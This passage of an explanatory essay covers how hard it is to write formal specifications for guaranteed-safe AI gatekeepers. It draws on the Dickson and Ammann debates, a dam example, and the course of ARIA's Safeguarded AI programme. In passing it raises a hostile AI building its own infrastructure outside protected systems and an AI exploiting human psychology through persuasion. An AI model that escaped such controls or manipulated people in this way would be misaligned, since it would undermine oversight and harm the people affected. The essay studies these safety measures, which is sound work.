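Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that anyone can specify the harms that matter most. One of his examples is a DNA synthesizer that comes with a proof that its products are harmless. The proof would need a full definition of harm, covering both new viruses and DNA inserted into human cells, and a model precise enough to predict what a new virus does to a human body over several years. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds compares the biology this would take to a thousand years of progress.

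Dickson's other main example, misinformation, is hard even to define. A genuine photograph presented out of context can mislead people, and he asks whether a specification should treat it as fact or misinformation.

One reader replied that the real proposal was narrower than the one Dickson criticised, and included machines that provably can't make certain pathogens. If the specification is a fixed list of forbidden sequences, applying it is almost as simple as checking that a list is sorted. But the machine could still make a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list. Dickson's objection does apply to a more ambitious example from Dalrymple and colleagues, in which the system must reject any sequence that could be used to produce pathogens, toxic chemicals or other harmful substances.

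It is easier to write a specification that protects a system from outside threats than one that prevents it from harming other systems. A commenter on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* accepts that a program could come with a proof that it never runs two motors in opposite directions, or that it resists many kinds of attack. But he can't see how anyone would specify that the program never triggers an unknown bug in somebody else's database. The specification would have to describe every system that the program might contact.

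Omohundro says in the same discussion that he is focused on protecting infrastructure. For example, a specification could require that a defined class of attackers can't extract a system's cryptographic keys. The system's owner can state that requirement without describing everything outside the system. Another commenter points out that this would be only a partial solution, because a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure elsewhere.

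### Conservative limits, second drafts and audits

Ammann, who also worked on the Guaranteed Safe AI paper, answers Dickson and other critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She argues that a world model can be reliable without being exact. For example, it can predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature.

For the dam, a cautious model could assume there may be people anywhere on the riverbanks. The verifier would then reject the release of 300 even if nobody had told the AI about the campsite. But if the model also assumed people might be standing in the river, the verifier could reject every release, including one needed to stop the dam from overflowing. Ammann's 2026 plan for the Safeguarded AI programme mentions another kind of specification, which limits the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. That would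 allow a release that is risky but safer than waiting, although somebody would still have to choose the limit.

Caution is less useful when the danger comes from how people respond. One critic of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* finds it "risible" that anyone will specify and verify non-trivial safety properties. Another commenter asks how to write a specification that stops an AI from exploiting human psychology. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people as a set of possible behaviours instead of predicting what each person will do. But if the set includes every possible reaction to a message, some will be harmful, so the verifier will reject every message. The verifier can approve a message only if the model rules some reactions out, and no one knows enough about psychology to do that reliably for an AI skilled at persuasion.

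Dalrymple and colleagues also propose using several specifications. The same approach could help with world models. If one AI system's model included the campsite and another's didn't, software could find that the models disagree about a release of 300, and the dam's operator could easily say which is right. But if both systems worked from the same map and it left out the campsite, their models would agree and the operator would see no warning. The experiments on separately written programs suggest that such shared mistakes would be common.

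A human auditor could miss the campsite too, because nothing in the town-only model is false. Spotting the omission takes local knowledge, which is a good reason to publish specifications and world models. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that publication would let regulators and the public challenge a developer's assumptions. The campsite's owner, for example, might notice the omission immediately. Ammann adds that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that this one at least makes them explicit. That is an advantage when somebody has written the assumption down, but nobody knew they were making an assumption by leaving out the campsite.

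### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body, began its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme in mid-2024 to put these ideas into practice. According to ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024), the aim was to build gatekeepers for particular uses, such as balancing an electricity grid or improving clinical trials.

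In late 2025 the programme cancelled plans to develop specialised AI models because it expected ordinary AI progress to provide many of the same abilities (ARIA, 2025). It moved the £18 million set aside for this work into tools for modelling and verification. It later cancelled a second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity its main application. Ammann, who has replaced Dalrymple as director, also thinks that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme doesn't cite the difficulty of writing specifications as a reason for these changes, but it has moved to an area where they are easier to write.

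In May 2026, Ammann's programme offered £20 million for three to six teams to build verified security software and for a separate team to attack it. The call for proposals acknowledges that a specification may be incomplete and may not cover real attacks. Teams work in eight-week cycles, with six weeks for building, one for the attack and one for review. The attackers can watch the work throughout, and no organisation can be on both sides. Teams must publish their specifications and proofs, and the programme will judge how precise and complete the specifications are. People who run critical infrastructure will help make the specifications realistic.

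The first teams were due to start in September 2026. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, applicants in the latest round were due to hear back by 30 November, and the programme ends in late 2027.

Having a separate team attack a piece of software is a good way to find gaps in its specification, because the team looks for harm that the people who wrote it didn't think of. The team can attack a copy of the software without hurting anyone, but nobody can test a specification for preventing pandemics in the same way.

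One example in the call is software that controls who can connect to a private network. The specification requires that only authorised devices can find and reach the machines the access policy allows. The proof takes the policy and the devices' identities as given. This makes the specification precise, but leaves the network's owner to decide who should have access.

A general AI system has no single owner who can make such decisions for everyone it affects. Ammann's programme has funded six teams to study questions like this, including how specifications can reflect society's values. Her plan also includes ways to help groups discuss which risks they accept and to combine their preferences when they disagree. In the dam example, a large release might flood the campsite but protect the town from a worse flood later. Both groups could learn from a better world model how large the risks are,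 but they would still have to agree on which ones the specification should allow.
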